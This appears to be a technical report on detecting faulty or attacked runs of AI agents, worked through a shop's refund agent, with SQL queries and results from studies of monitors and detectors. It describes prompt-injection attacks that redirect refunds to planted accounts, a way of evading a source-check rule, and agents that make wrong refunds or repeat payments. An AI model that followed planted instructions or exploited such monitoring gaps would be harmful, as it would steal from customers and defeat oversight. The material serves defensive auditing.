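A model writes its response token by token, so long responses take longer. If past calls to the shop's model took about 0.4 seconds plus 0.02 seconds per output token, the expected time is 1.2 seconds for 40 tokens and 6 seconds for 280. The 6-second call was therefore normal if it produced 280 tokens. The shop can divide the actual time by the expected time and compute the robust score from the logarithm of that ratio. The token count should include any hidden reasoning. For agents with long contexts, the expected time should also depend on the number of input tokens.

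The shop also needs a separate baseline for each model. In a test reported in *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026), diagnosing a fault from sensor data took 14.4 seconds with one model and 4.5 seconds with another.

Tools differ even more in how long they take. If half the calls in a baseline are order lookups that take about 0.1 seconds and the other half are model calls that take about 1.2 seconds, the median is around 0.65 seconds and the MAD around 0.55. A lookup that takes 1.2 seconds, 12 times as long as usual, then scores 0.7 and looks normal.

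The shop can correct for load by comparing each call with others made in the same few minutes. If all of them are slow, the provider or the network is probably busy, but if only one is slow, the cause is more likely in that call. *LatencyPrism* makes a similar comparison between parallel processes that should behave alike, and in tests it traced delays to faults in processors, graphics chips and the connections between them.

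Correcting latency for output length and load can hide faults. An agent that writes 280 tokens where 40 would do looks normal after the length correction. An outage that affects every call looks normal after the load correction. The shop should therefore also track output length and uncorrected latency.

### What slow and fast calls can mean

An unusual time is only a reason to look at the call, since the same delay can have several causes:

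| Call | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Slow model call | The provider is overloaded | Other calls at the same time |
| Slow model call | The context has grown very long | Input tokens |
| Slow payment call | The first attempt timed out and the harness tried again | Number of requests at the payment gateway |
| Fast model call | The response broke off early | Output tokens and the recorded reason for stopping |
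| Fast model call | A smaller model answered | The model name that the provider reported |
| Fast payment call | A test stand-in answered instead of the payment system | The payment reference number |

The slow payment call should be checked because both attempts may have gone through, giving the customer two refunds. Fast calls are easy to overlook because most latency alarms are triggered only by slow ones. But if the payment system normally takes two seconds and `issue_refund` returns "ok" after five milliseconds, the request probably never reached the payment system. In that case, the customer gets a message about a refund that won't arrive.

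The query below uses the median and MAD that a nightly job stores for each group of comparable calls. The job skips groups that have fewer than 50 calls or a MAD of zero.

```
SELECT call_id, seconds, expected_seconds,
       0.6745 * (log_ratio - base_median) / base_mad AS score
FROM calls
JOIN baseline USING (call_group)
WHERE started_at > now() - interval '1 day'
  AND 0.6745 * abs(log_ratio - base_median) > 3.5 * base_mad
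ORDER BY abs(log_ratio - base_median) / base_mad DESC;
```

Existing logs may need some preparation before an analyst can measure latency. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions*, the documentation for an agent that handles computer incidents, describes separate events for the start and end of each model call and tool call. An analyst has to pair these events by their call identifier to get the latency of a tool call. A call that never finishes has no end event, so it is missing from the results even though it is the worst delay. The shop should therefore also list calls that began more than a few minutes ago and have neither ended nor returned an error.

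### Choosing the baseline

The baseline window should be long enough to cover normal variation but short enough to keep the runs comparable. Four full weeks is a reasonable start for the shop, since it includes each day of the week four times. The window should end before the day under review, so that a new fault doesn't distort the baseline.

Baseline windows that move forward every day adapt to slow changes, including bad ones. If latency rises by 2% a week, it almost triples within a year, yet no single call looks unusual. To catch this, the shop can keep a second, fixed baseline from a month that someone has checked, and compare the current median with it.

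The choice of average matters here too. The CNCF post recommends an alert when a session costs more than a set multiple of the agent's rolling average. Suppose nine sessions cost 10 cents each and a tenth got stuck in a loop and cost 20 dollars. The mean is 2.09 dollars, so an alert set at five times the mean would not fire for a session under 10.45 dollars. The median is still 10 cents, which would put the limit at 50 cents.

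Each group should contain calls that ought to behave alike. For latency, this usually means the same agent, model and tool, and for retrieval scores, the same index version, search method and position in the run. Very narrow groups contain too few calls for a stable median, so the shop can use the narrowest group that has at least 50 calls. A baseline may also need to be specific to the dataset and the way passages are encoded. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), a study of detectors for planted passages, used 500 clean queries to set the thresholds of its detectors, including one based on the spread of scores, and set them again for each dataset and each way of encoding the passages.

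A new agent has no history, so the baseline table has no matching group and the latency query leaves out the agent's calls without warning. Someone could take the empty result to mean that nothing is wrong. The shop should report these calls as "no baseline". Until it has enough data, it can use a baseline from a similar agent or from test runs, set generous fixed limits and have someone read a random sample of the runs.

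Updates can cause the opposite problem, making nearly every run look unusual. If the log records the versions of the model, index and harness, the shop can start a new baseline whenever one of them changes. For an index, it can prepare the baseline in advance. The standard upgrade that Zhao and colleagues describe builds the new index alongside the old one and tests it before switching customers over. Before the switch, the shop can send last month's recorded queries to both indexes and collect the new index's typical scores.

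Some changes come without notice, for example when a provider replaces a model but keeps its name. If a fifth of all calls exceed the threshold within an hour, one alarm about the whole group is more useful than hundreds about single calls. The shop should then read some of the affected runs before it resets the baseline. Otherwise, if the new model has a fault, the new baseline will treat the faulty behavior as normal and the alarms will stop.

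## Anomaly signals in actions: unusual tool arguments and unapproved automated runs

The refund run was unusual only in its amount, so the shop also needs to check the arguments of each tool call. Because rule 12 let the agent refund any sum without asking anyone, the shop should separately check whether someone had approved each action.

### Four checks on a refund

The shop can check an argument in four ways, and each takes more data than the one before:

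1. A format check tests whether the argument has the right type. It needs only the tool's definition.
2. A range check tests whether the value is within limits that the shop has set. It needs those limits.
3. A rarity check compares the value with past calls by the same agent to the same tool. It needs a baseline.
4. A source check compares the value with the place it should have come from. It needs the earlier steps of the run and a rule that names the right source for each argument. For a refund amount, the source is the paid total in the order lookup.

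Suppose the shop has since introduced a 500-dollar cap and lets `issue_refund` take a bank account number for customers whose card has expired. An attacker hides an account number in an email that the agent reads, and the agent sends a customer's 62-dollar refund to that account. In another run, a customer returns a coffee machine that cost 1,240 dollars, and the agent writes the amount as the text "1,240.00" instead of a number.

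| Check | 48,213 dollars for the kettle | 62 dollars to the planted account | 1,240 dollars for the coffee machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Pass | Pass | Fail: text instead of a number |
| Range | Pass: rule 12 allowed any amount | Pass | Fail: above the cap |
| Rarity | Fail: score 8.0 | Pass: score 0.5 | Fail: score 3.9 |
| Source | Fail: the paid total was 48.20 | Fail: the account isn't in the customer's record | Pass: equals the paid total |

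The rarity scores are robust scores on the logarithm of the refund amount, with the usual threshold of 3.5. They assume a median refund of 40 dollars and a median absolute deviation (MAD) of 0.6 on the log scale. The theft passes the first three checks, while the proper refund for the coffee machine fails all three. A rarity check on the account number wouldn't have helped, because almost every customer's account is new to the shop.

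Range checks are easy to get wrong. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes a prototype that blocked payments above a ceiling but let through the special value NaN ("not a number"). Testing whether NaN is greater than a number always returns false, so the check did not block it. The corrected check requires a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

Mellafe Zuvic also examined the public code of three widely used toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but none checks by default whether the agent is authorized to use the specific values in a call. A developer can add such a check, but a shop that relies on the defaults would have only the format check and any limits the payment system imposes.

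Simple checks do catch many mistakes. *StateMirror* (2026) reports 9,595 confirmed hallucinated tool calls in recorded runs of coding agents. The harness rejected 4,880 of them, and the other 4,715 failed during execution. But the researchers found these calls by looking for rejections and errors, so the count leaves out wrong calls that succeed, such as the kettle refund.

### Checking where a value came from

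A source check has to compare the amount with the field that holds the paid total. Searching the run for the value isn't enough, because the number 48213 appears in the customer's message, in the first tool call and probably in the lookup result, and those matches would seem to support the amount.

Language models make a similar mistake when they judge tool arguments. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, tested this on 257 requests. They moved the correct value of an argument into a list returned by an earlier tool call, along with seven wrong values. In one version, the judge could see the correct value. In the other, the software cut off the tool result before the correct value, but a wrong value remained visible.

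AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct value gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. The four judges reached 92% to nearly 100% when they could see the correct value, but only 40% to 49% when it was cut off. When the cut-off correct value was compared only with the visible wrong value, their AUROC was 27% to 40%, so they usually scored the visible wrong value higher.

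In another test, Ma and colleagues took 59 wrong values that also occurred somewhere in the run and showed the judges the passages containing them. Three of the four judges accepted between 28 and 49 of them, while the largest, with 27 billion parameters, accepted only two. All the judges were fairly small, and the language models among them had their reasoning switched off, so stronger models may do better.

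Giving judges the complete run fixed the problem with cut-off values for the three that could take the longer input. It didn't help with correct values that appear nowhere in the run, such as those the agent had to infer. For these, a separate model read the whole run without seeing the proposed value and wrote down what the value should be. The judge then compared this answer with the proposed value. On the test with hidden values, this raised every judge's AUROC above 98%.

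The shop can likewise determine the correct refund from the order record before looking at what the agent requested. A rule can do this for a full refund. If one item in an order of five is damaged, a model could work out the expected amount from the customer's message and the price list.

The source check also helps against planted instructions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied it to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails and documents an agent reads. In AgentDojo's simulated bank, a rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of successful attacks but also flagged 11 of 25 harmless runs. A rule that flagged only transfers to accounts not already in the user's account data caught 70.0% of the attacks and flagged six of the 25 harmless runs. Across 700 harmless runs,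 including runs from other models, the second rule removed 75 of the first rule's false alarms and added none.

An attacker who knows about the rule can get around its first version, because that version accepted any account number that appeared after a label such as "recipient:". When the researchers planted one such line in each of 403 flagged runs, the rule stopped flagging 94% of them. A stricter version accepted an account number only from the result of a lookup that the agent had made. None of the planted lines worked against it, and it caught as many attacks as before. The two versions gave identical results on runs without planted lines, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the weakness. The stricter rule still fails if the attacker controls the system that answers the lookup.

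### What content adds to metadata

The checks so far use hand-written rules for a particular tool. A detector can also learn from labelled examples which calls look suspicious, with or without using the calls' content.

In May 2026, Zavrak tested how much the content of Model Context Protocol (MCP) traffic matters. MCP is a common protocol that agents use to call tools run by separate servers. It gives the model each tool's name, description and input schema (*TraceAegis*, 2025). If the shop offered its order database through an MCP server, any agent that supports the protocol could use it. Because calls to different tools have the same structure, one monitor can read all of them.

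*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) uses 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions from the RAS-Eval benchmark. The sessions cover 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. The attacker changed a tool call's arguments, its result or, in 82% of cases, both.

One set of detectors received only metadata: the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of the arguments. Another received embeddings of the arguments and responses. For each kind of data, the table gives the same type of detector's AUROC, which here is the chance that an attacked session scores higher than a normal one.

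| Data | Test tasks also used in training | New tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Metadata seems to work well when the same tasks appear in training and testing, because the detector can learn which tools go with which task. On new tasks, metadata does only somewhat better than guessing. Content accounts for most of the difference in results, and the choice of detector matters less. The best result on new tasks, 0.975, came from an ordinary method based on decision trees.

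That detector caught 92.7% of the attacks and flagged 7.1% of normal sessions. At that rate, 10,000 normal sessions a month would produce about 700 false alarms. On a second benchmark, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was only 0.784.

The results are weakest for cases like the kettle refund, where only an argument is wrong. In one test with content, a detector caught 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and results, but only 21 of the 57 that changed arguments alone. Zavrak explains that replacing a single value, such as a file path, changes the embedding very little. The embeddings of "amount 48213" and "amount 48.20" might be close, although a simple numeric comparison tells the two amounts apart.

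The data may also have made detection easier than it would be in practice. All the attacked sessions came from one model, while the normal ones came from eight, so the detector could partly have learned that model's writing style. Zavrak checked that metadata couldn't identify the model but couldn't rule out that content could. The study used no production logs. Its main finding still means that an organization that logs only tool names and durations can't search later for attacks of this kind.

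### Triggers and approvals

A refund can be for the right amount and still be unauthorized. To check for this, the shop needs to know what started the run and who approved the refund.

The trigger is whatever started a run. There are four kinds:

- A person: a member of staff asks the agent to do something.
- A schedule: a job starts at a set time, such as every night at 2:00.
- An event: a message arrives or a payment fails, and software starts the agent.
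- Another agent: one agent hands a task to a second.

A run is automated if anything other than a member of staff triggers it. The kettle refund is an automated run because an event, the arrival of a customer's message, started it. Although a person wrote the message, a customer can't authorize her own refund.

An approval record holds who allowed which action, when, and for how long. It may cover a single payment or give standing permission, as rule 12 did. An approval matches an action if it meets five conditions:

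- The approver gave it before the action.
- The approver was entitled to give it.
- It was for this agent, in this version.
- It covers these arguments.
- It had not expired.

This query lists the actions of automated runs for which no such approval exists:

```
SELECT a.run_id, a.trigger_type, a.tool, a.amount, a.started_at
FROM actions a
WHERE a.trigger_type IN ('schedule', 'event', 'agent')
  AND a.has_side_effect
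  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1
    FROM approvals p
    JOIN entitlements e
      ON  e.person = p.approved_by
      AND e.tool = p.tool
      AND p.approved_at >= e.valid_from
      AND p.approved_at <  e.valid_until
    WHERE p.decision = 'approved'
      AND p.agent = a.agent
      AND p.agent_version = a.agent_version
      AND p.tool = a.tool
      AND (p.arguments_hash = a.arguments_hash
           OR a.amount <= p.standing_limit)
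      AND p.approved_at < a.started_at
      AND p.expires_at  > a.started_at
  )
ORDER BY a.started_at;
```

The hash matches a single approval to its exact arguments, and `standing_limit` is the highest amount that a standing approval allows. The query omits runs with no recorded trigger, so the shop should list those separately. Approvals that don't expire need an end date far in the future, because an empty field never matches and would cause false alarms.

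If the shop stores rule 12 as a standing approval without a limit, the query won't list the refund of 48,213 dollars, because the agent had permission to make it. The query would list a correct refund of 48.20 dollars if the approval had expired the day before. The shop needs both the argument checks and the approval query because they detect different problems.

Some products already log much of the necessary data. Microsoft's incident-handling agent records each approval or rejection as an event, and its incident records show whether the agent acted autonomously or under review. Every event also includes a conversation identifier, which an analyst could use to help match approvals to tool calls. The identifier is not enough by itself, because an approval to restart one server would then seem to cover deleting another in the same conversation.

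An approval can also match too many actions. Suppose a manager approves one refund of 300 dollars. The payment goes through, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent pays a second time. Both payments match the approval, so the query lists neither.

In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents repeat themselves in this way by giving models from three families 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes. The agent requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% when the confirmation was lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a handoff or restart. The researchers created the uncertainty in every run, so these rates don't show how often agents repeat requests in normal operation.

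Single-use permission tokens didn't prevent the second action in these tests, because the system issued a new token for the repeated request. Xu and colleagues instead count how many times each approval is used and keep the count outside the agent. They also send the payment system the same identifier on every retry so it can detect repeats. For an audit, the shop can log the approval's identifier with each payment and list approvals with more payments than they allow.

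### Hard cases

A scheduled job can keep its approval after its task has changed. Suppose a manager approved a nightly job that refunds orders cancelled before shipping. Months later, a colleague edits its instructions to include orders that customers say never arrived. The job's name and start time are the same, but nobody approved the new task. The approval should include a hash of the instructions, the tool definitions and the limits, and the query should compare that hash with one computed from what ran.

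This creates extra work, because even correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash. Including the agent version in the query does too, because each software update would invalidate every standing approval. The shop can decide in advance which changes need a new approval and have someone confirm that the others are minor. Even with an exact match, someone could change which orders the job handles without a new approval if the job reads its list of orders from a file that anyone can edit.

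When one agent starts another, the second agent's log may contain only the first agent's name, so an investigator has to follow the chain back to a person or an approved schedule. SC Media suggests picking any agent credential in use and checking whether the system can produce the complete chain within two minutes. The shop can do this with a query that repeatedly looks up the parent of each run, if the logs include the parent's identifier for every handoff.

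Agents can exceed what a person approved even when every run traces back to that person. If a manager lets a support agent refund up to 500 dollars in total, and that agent starts five payment agents with a limit of 500 dollars each, together they could pay out 2,500 dollars without any of them exceeding its own limit. In the design by Xu and colleagues, an agent can pass on a narrower permission but not a wider one, and whatever it passes on comes out of its own allowance.

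The condition about the agent can't be checked when agents share a service account. If three agents and an old script all log in to the payment system as "refunds", the payment log records only that name. Infosecurity Magazine recommends a separate identity and a named owner for every agent. Until the shop sets these up, it can match payments to runs by their reference numbers. Any payment that matches no run deserves attention, because something used the account without leaving a record in the agents' logs.

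If the manager approves the 300-dollar refund an hour after the agent paid it, the query correctly lists the payment. A late approval may have a good reason, such as an emergency at night, so the shop can record late approvals as a separate category, but it shouldn't let anyone backdate them. The approval system should set the time itself, and its clock should agree with the harness's. Otherwise, an approval given two seconds after the action could appear to have come before it.

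Finally, an approver may accept every request without reading it, and the query will still find a valid approval for each action. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove this is happening, since the agent may usually be right. But suppose the shop knows from grading old runs that about 1% of requests are wrong. Among 400 requests, an approver should see about four wrong ones, and the chance of seeing none is only 1.8%. If the approver rejected none of them and typically decided within two seconds, the approvals provide little assurance.

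The shop could test this by occasionally inserting a clearly wrong request that the harness won't carry out. It should also log what the approver's screen displayed, because a manager who saw only "Refund order 48213?" can't have approved the amount.

### Rules about the order of events

The condition that an approval comes before an action is an example of a rule about order. Such rules can be written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a policy language for agents, has three operators that refer to the past. PREVIOUS refers to the event just before the current one. ONCE requires that something happened at some earlier point, and SINCE requires that a condition has held from a past event until now. Each can have a time window. In simplified notation, the shop could write:

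```
issue_refund(order, amount) requires
    ONCE within 24 hours: approved(order, amount)

issue_refund(order, amount) requires
    (order not changed) SINCE approved(order, amount)
```

Unlike the query, the second rule catches cases where a customer changes the order after the manager has approved the refund. *LEANGUARD* comes with a mathematical proof that its software evaluates such rules correctly, but the proof doesn't help if nobody logged the approval.

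Missing approvals and timestamps are a serious limitation of the logs that researchers currently use. Shah and Kathrotia cite this finding from Kekatos and colleagues, who searched three public collections of recorded runs used in security research. They found explicit approvals in none of 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, six of 483 from STAC and two of 571 from R-Judge. All three collections preserve the order of tool calls, but none includes the actual times.

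The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one type of risky action, such as deleting data, making a payment or sending information to outsiders. Without approvals in the log, a rule that "a payment needs an earlier approval" flags every payment. A list of risky tool names would have flagged the same actions.

This explains why the rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs on AgentDojo, along with 70.1% of successful attacks. In the simulated bank, where payments are routine, they flagged 97.4% of the attacks but also 79.2% of the harmless runs. That false-positive rate might be acceptable for choosing runs for a person to read, but not for blocking payments automatically.

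Rules with time windows couldn't be tested on these logs, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote short logs of their own to show that such rules work. A rule that consent lasts 24 hours allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. This confirms that the monitor handles time correctly, but it doesn't show how many real violations such a rule would catch. Rules that use only the sequence of tool calls still work without timestamps. For example, the shop could require an order lookup before every refund, although the kettle run would satisfy that rule.

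An approval field in the log doesn't help if nobody has a chance to approve anything. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and the agent then works alone. STAC has conversations with several user messages. Of its 483 runs, 39 contain wording that grants permission, but only three have it before the harmful step.

The researchers compared these with 1,980 runs from τ-bench, whose customer-service agents must ask for confirmation before they change anything. In 52.5% of the runs, the user gave permission before the change. The researchers couldn't use τ-bench to measure how well the rules detect attacks, because it has no labelled ones.

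All of these logs come from benchmarks, so the finding doesn't establish how often companies record approvals. Microsoft's agent, for example, logs both approvals and times. But the finding does mean that the published results provide little evidence of how well rules about order would work on a complete log. The shop could test this by applying the two refund rules to a month of its own runs, then reading every run they flag and a sample of the rest.

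## How well automatic detectors find abnormal runs

The shop's rules about amounts, accounts and approvals catch only the mistakes someone anticipated. A trained detector instead learns from stored runs what a normal run looks like, or what separates good runs from bad ones. It then scores each new run and flags any that score above a threshold.

### Four measures and the base rate

Suppose the shop has grown, and its agents now complete 100,000 runs a day, of which 100 go wrong. A detector sorts one day's runs as follows:

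| | Bad runs | Good runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 94,905 |

Recall is the share of bad runs that the detector flags, here 95%. The false positive rate is the share of good runs that it flags, here 5%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad, here 95 out of 5,090, or 1.9%.

F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high:

```
F1        = 2 * precision * recall / (precision + recall)

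precision = b * recall / (b * recall + (1 - b) * false positive rate)
```

Here b is the base rate, the share of all runs that are bad. The shop's detector has an F1 of 0.04, but on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad runs, it would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.95. The shop's F1 is lower because its good runs outnumber bad ones 999 to 1. The detector's false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be real.

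Published tests usually contain a much higher share of bad runs than a working system produces, so precision and F1 measured on them are poor predictors of performance in daily use. The false positive rate is more informative. Papers often omit it, but a reader can usually calculate it from the other figures.

### Classifiers on summary features

For *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) collected traces from two multi-agent systems, one that answers questions about the stock market and one that researches and writes texts. They reduced each trace to 16 features, such as token counts, durations, the number of tool calls and the model's version. For the stock system, they combined 525 questions with three models and three versions of the instructions. That makes 4,725 runs, which equals the sum of their normal and abnormal runs, although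 the paper gives the total as 4,275.

A run counted as abnormal if it had a recorded error, left the path an expert had set for the question, or called any agent or tool more than once. 62% of the stock runs were abnormal by this standard.

The researchers used 70% of the runs for training, 15% for choosing settings and 15% for testing. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees from runs labelled good or bad. SVDD learns only from good runs, drawing a boundary around them and flagging any run outside it. K-means sorts unlabelled runs into clusters and treats small or sparse clusters as abnormal.

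| Detector | Stock: precision | Stock: recall | Writing: precision | Writing: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 99.8% | 97.0% | 93.4% | 98.8% |
| SVDD | 97.9% | 96.4% | 87.5% | 97.7% |
| K-means | 83.3% | 95.4% | 90.9% | 81.4% |

These results are less impressive than they look because the features contain almost the same information as the label. A run that calls a tool twice is abnormal by definition, and the features include the numbers of tool calls and distinct steps. These counts ranked among the most important features for both XGBoost and SVDD. A database query could find every repeated call and recorded error without any training.

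The detectors missed runs that departed from the expected path, the only kind of anomaly that can't be found by counting alone. XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 abnormal stock runs in the test, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. These were typically short runs that had taken a wrong path without repeating a step or producing an error. Both detectors would also classify the kettle refund as normal.

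### Unproductive loops

An agent often has good reason to call a tool twice, for example to look up the share prices of two companies it is comparing. In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish productive loops, in which each step makes progress, from bad loops, which repeat work without producing new information. They labelled 1,575 runs of a similar stock-market system and found bad loops in only 57, or 3.6%. Pathak and colleagues used a stricter definition and put 31% of their stock runs in the loop category.

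George and colleagues tried four methods:

| Method | What it flags | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call graph | One step starting another unusually often | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Call sequence | A series of steps that recurs unusually often | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Similar outputs | Neighbouring steps with nearly the same output | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Sequence, then outputs | A recurring series whose outputs are also similar | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

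The similarity check, which compares embeddings, often wrongly matched the price histories of two companies as the same information. Combining it with the sequence check removed most of the false alarms. The combined method's accuracy was 98%, but a detector that flagged nothing would have reached 96%. George and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on the same labelled runs they used to measure accuracy, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on new runs.

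*DeLoop* (2026) uses a simpler definition. A step is a repeat if the agent has already made the same call with the same arguments and received the same result. In one example, an agent counting groups of servers forgets to mark a server as visited, so the same search returns the same server three times. The shop can find such repeats with a query:

```
SELECT run_id, tool, arguments_hash, result_hash,
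       COUNT(*) AS times
FROM tool_calls
GROUP BY run_id, tool, arguments_hash, result_hash
HAVING COUNT(*) > 1
ORDER BY times DESC;
```

The harness should standardize the arguments before hashing them, so that an extra space doesn't hide a repeat. The query for repeated calls will still miss repeats if the agent rewords the same search each time or the tool puts the current time in every result. It will also flag an agent that properly checks twice whether a payment has cleared.

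A scanner can find some endless loops in an agent's code before it runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes one that searched 6,549 agent projects and reported 74 possible loops. Reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In one project, the harness kept prompting the model for a plan until it could parse the answer, with no limit on attempts. These figures don't show how many loops the scanner missed.

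### Models of normal tool order

*TraceAegis* builds a profile of one agent from its past normal runs, using only the order, inputs and outputs of its tool calls. An agent that directs patients to hospital departments shows how this works:

1. The software assigns each tool to a level. The agent always extracts the symptoms first, then analyses them, then contacts departments, so these tools occupy three levels. Orthopedics and psychiatry share a level because the agent can contact them in either order.
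2. It splits each run into units that follow the levels. A run that contacts both departments becomes two units, one for each.
3. A language model summarizes similar units into a rule, such as "knee or arm pain leads to orthopedics".
4. For a new run, the software first checks whether its units have occurred before. If they have, it checks whether the run meets the conditions in the rules.

A run fails the check on order if it contacts a department before extracting the symptoms. If it extracts the symptoms first but then sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, it passes that check and breaks a rule instead.

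The researchers built this agent and another that handles purchase requests, and generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar sequence of calls. The other half had a familiar sequence but a slightly altered request or tool result. The published figures imply that the test used equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs. The table compares the F1 of five language models working alone and with the profile:

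| Model | Clinic: alone | Clinic: with profile | Purchasing: alone | Purchasing: with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |

The profile helped every model, but F1 exceeded 0.94 only in the clinic, with three of the five models. Without the levels, the rules mixed up several departments, and DeepSeek-V3's F1 in the clinic fell to 0.756, worse than with no profile at all.

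The researchers also tested the method on a company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities, and it caught 132 of 140 planted departures from the normal path. In one attack, the agent wrote its report before it had verified the findings. The method's recall was therefore 94.3%, which the paper calls accuracy. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the agent's ordinary runs.

This approach suits agents that follow a fixed procedure. Each agent needs its own profile, and a new tool or redesigned workflow makes the old profile outdated. The method also never discards a relation it has learned, so a bad run included in the history could make the same fault look normal from then on.

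### Models that read the whole run

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a small neural network on 5,752 good runs. The network reads a run's steps in order and compresses them into a single vector. It learns to rebuild the steps from this vector and, at the same time, to keep the vector close to the task's vector. A run looks abnormal if its steps don't fit the task or if the network rebuilds them badly.

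For the test, GPT-5 inserted one to three unsuitable steps into good runs. In one altered run, an agent that was changing a customer's phone plan also searched for new apps to download. The small network had an F1 of 0.88 on runs written as plain-language commands and 0.94 on runs written as tool calls. It took 32 milliseconds per verdict on a graphics chip, compared with 557 to 892 for the language models that Advani tried as judges. The best of these models, Gemini Flash 1.5, had a slightly higher F1 on the two sets combined, at 0.95 compared with the network's 0.92.

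Advani also reports a recall of 0.86 on the attacked runs from RAS-Eval and 0.92 on the failed runs from Who&When. These test sets contained no good runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 1.00, as two of the language models did on Who&When.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter language model on good and bad runs. They started with successful runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated household tasks. They altered one step in each run and had another language model write the rest. Some altered runs fail, some waste steps, and others continue after the task is finished or has become impossible. The researchers paired each altered run with its original, for a total of 63,484 runs.

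The trained model had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for good and bad runs) of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% before training. More training data didn't always improve the score. Training on 50,000 runs gave 85.3%, while a model twice the size, trained on the full data, reached 79.0%.

A detector can also learn to suspect everything. Del Rosario (2025), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, trained a security model on 80,851 examples, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks. The model answered 74% of a set of multiple-choice security questions correctly. Del Rosario then gave it 30 traces to label as benign, suspicious or malicious:

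| | Labelled benign | Labelled suspicious | Labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 benign traces | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 15 malicious traces | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The false positive rate was 66.7%, higher than the recall of 60%. With only 15 benign traces, the true rate could be between about 40% and 85%. The model mistook a routine report for data theft when an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed it. It labeled no traces benign, so it could not separate the two groups. Del Rosario attributes this failure to the shortage of harmless workflows in the training data and found that better prompts didn't fix it.

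### Why the test results may not carry over

Most of these tests use artificial faults. Inserting a step makes a run longer, and Advani found that the network reconstructed long runs less accurately, even valid ones, so the score may partly reflect length. A real failure such as the kettle refund has no extra step, only a wrong number in an otherwise normal call. Advani acknowledges that using faults written by GPT-5 makes the evaluation somewhat circular.

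Near-copies of test runs in the training data can also inflate a detector's score. The detectors that Zavrak tested did worse on new tasks than on familiar ones. Pathak and colleagues had nine runs of each stock question. If they split the runs at random, almost every test run had another run of the same question in the training data. Liu and colleagues don't say that they kept each altered run in the same set as its original. If they didn't, about 90% of the test runs had their partner in the training data, with identical steps up to the alteration.

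Liu and colleagues trained a version of the model without any household tasks and tested it only on those. Its macro-F1 was 83.1%, almost the same as with household tasks included. This is good evidence that the model learned more than the details of particular tasks. But the same process produced the faults in every domain, so the model could still have learned to recognize how their software generates faulty runs.

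*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compared detectors with simple counts on 660 runs of customer-service agents, 596 of which failed to complete the task. None of the detectors in the table learned from labelled failures. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's internal activations | 0.787 |
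| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Loop detector modelled on George and colleagues' | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Embedding of the text | 0.551 |
| Mistral-24B as judge | 0.433 |

Counting steps did better than every other method except using activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The shop can't get activations from most hosted models, and even with them, the AUROC was only 0.624 for failures without any tool error. A length limit that works for one agent may be useless for another, because failed runs were longer than successful ones on airline tasks but slightly shorter on retail tasks.

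The text embedding's performance also depended heavily on which model wrote the customer's messages. Its AUROC was 0.805 on an earlier set of runs in which GPT-4o played the customer, but 0.547 when an open model did. A detector that does well with simulated customers may therefore fail with real ones.

### What the scores would mean at the shop

The published results are enough to estimate how several detectors would do at the shop's base rate of one bad run in 1,000. These estimates optimistically assume that recall and the false positive rate would stay the same.

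| Detector | False positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, stock runs | 0.4% | 99.8% | 21% |
| SVDD, stock runs | 3.3% | 97.9% | 2.8% |
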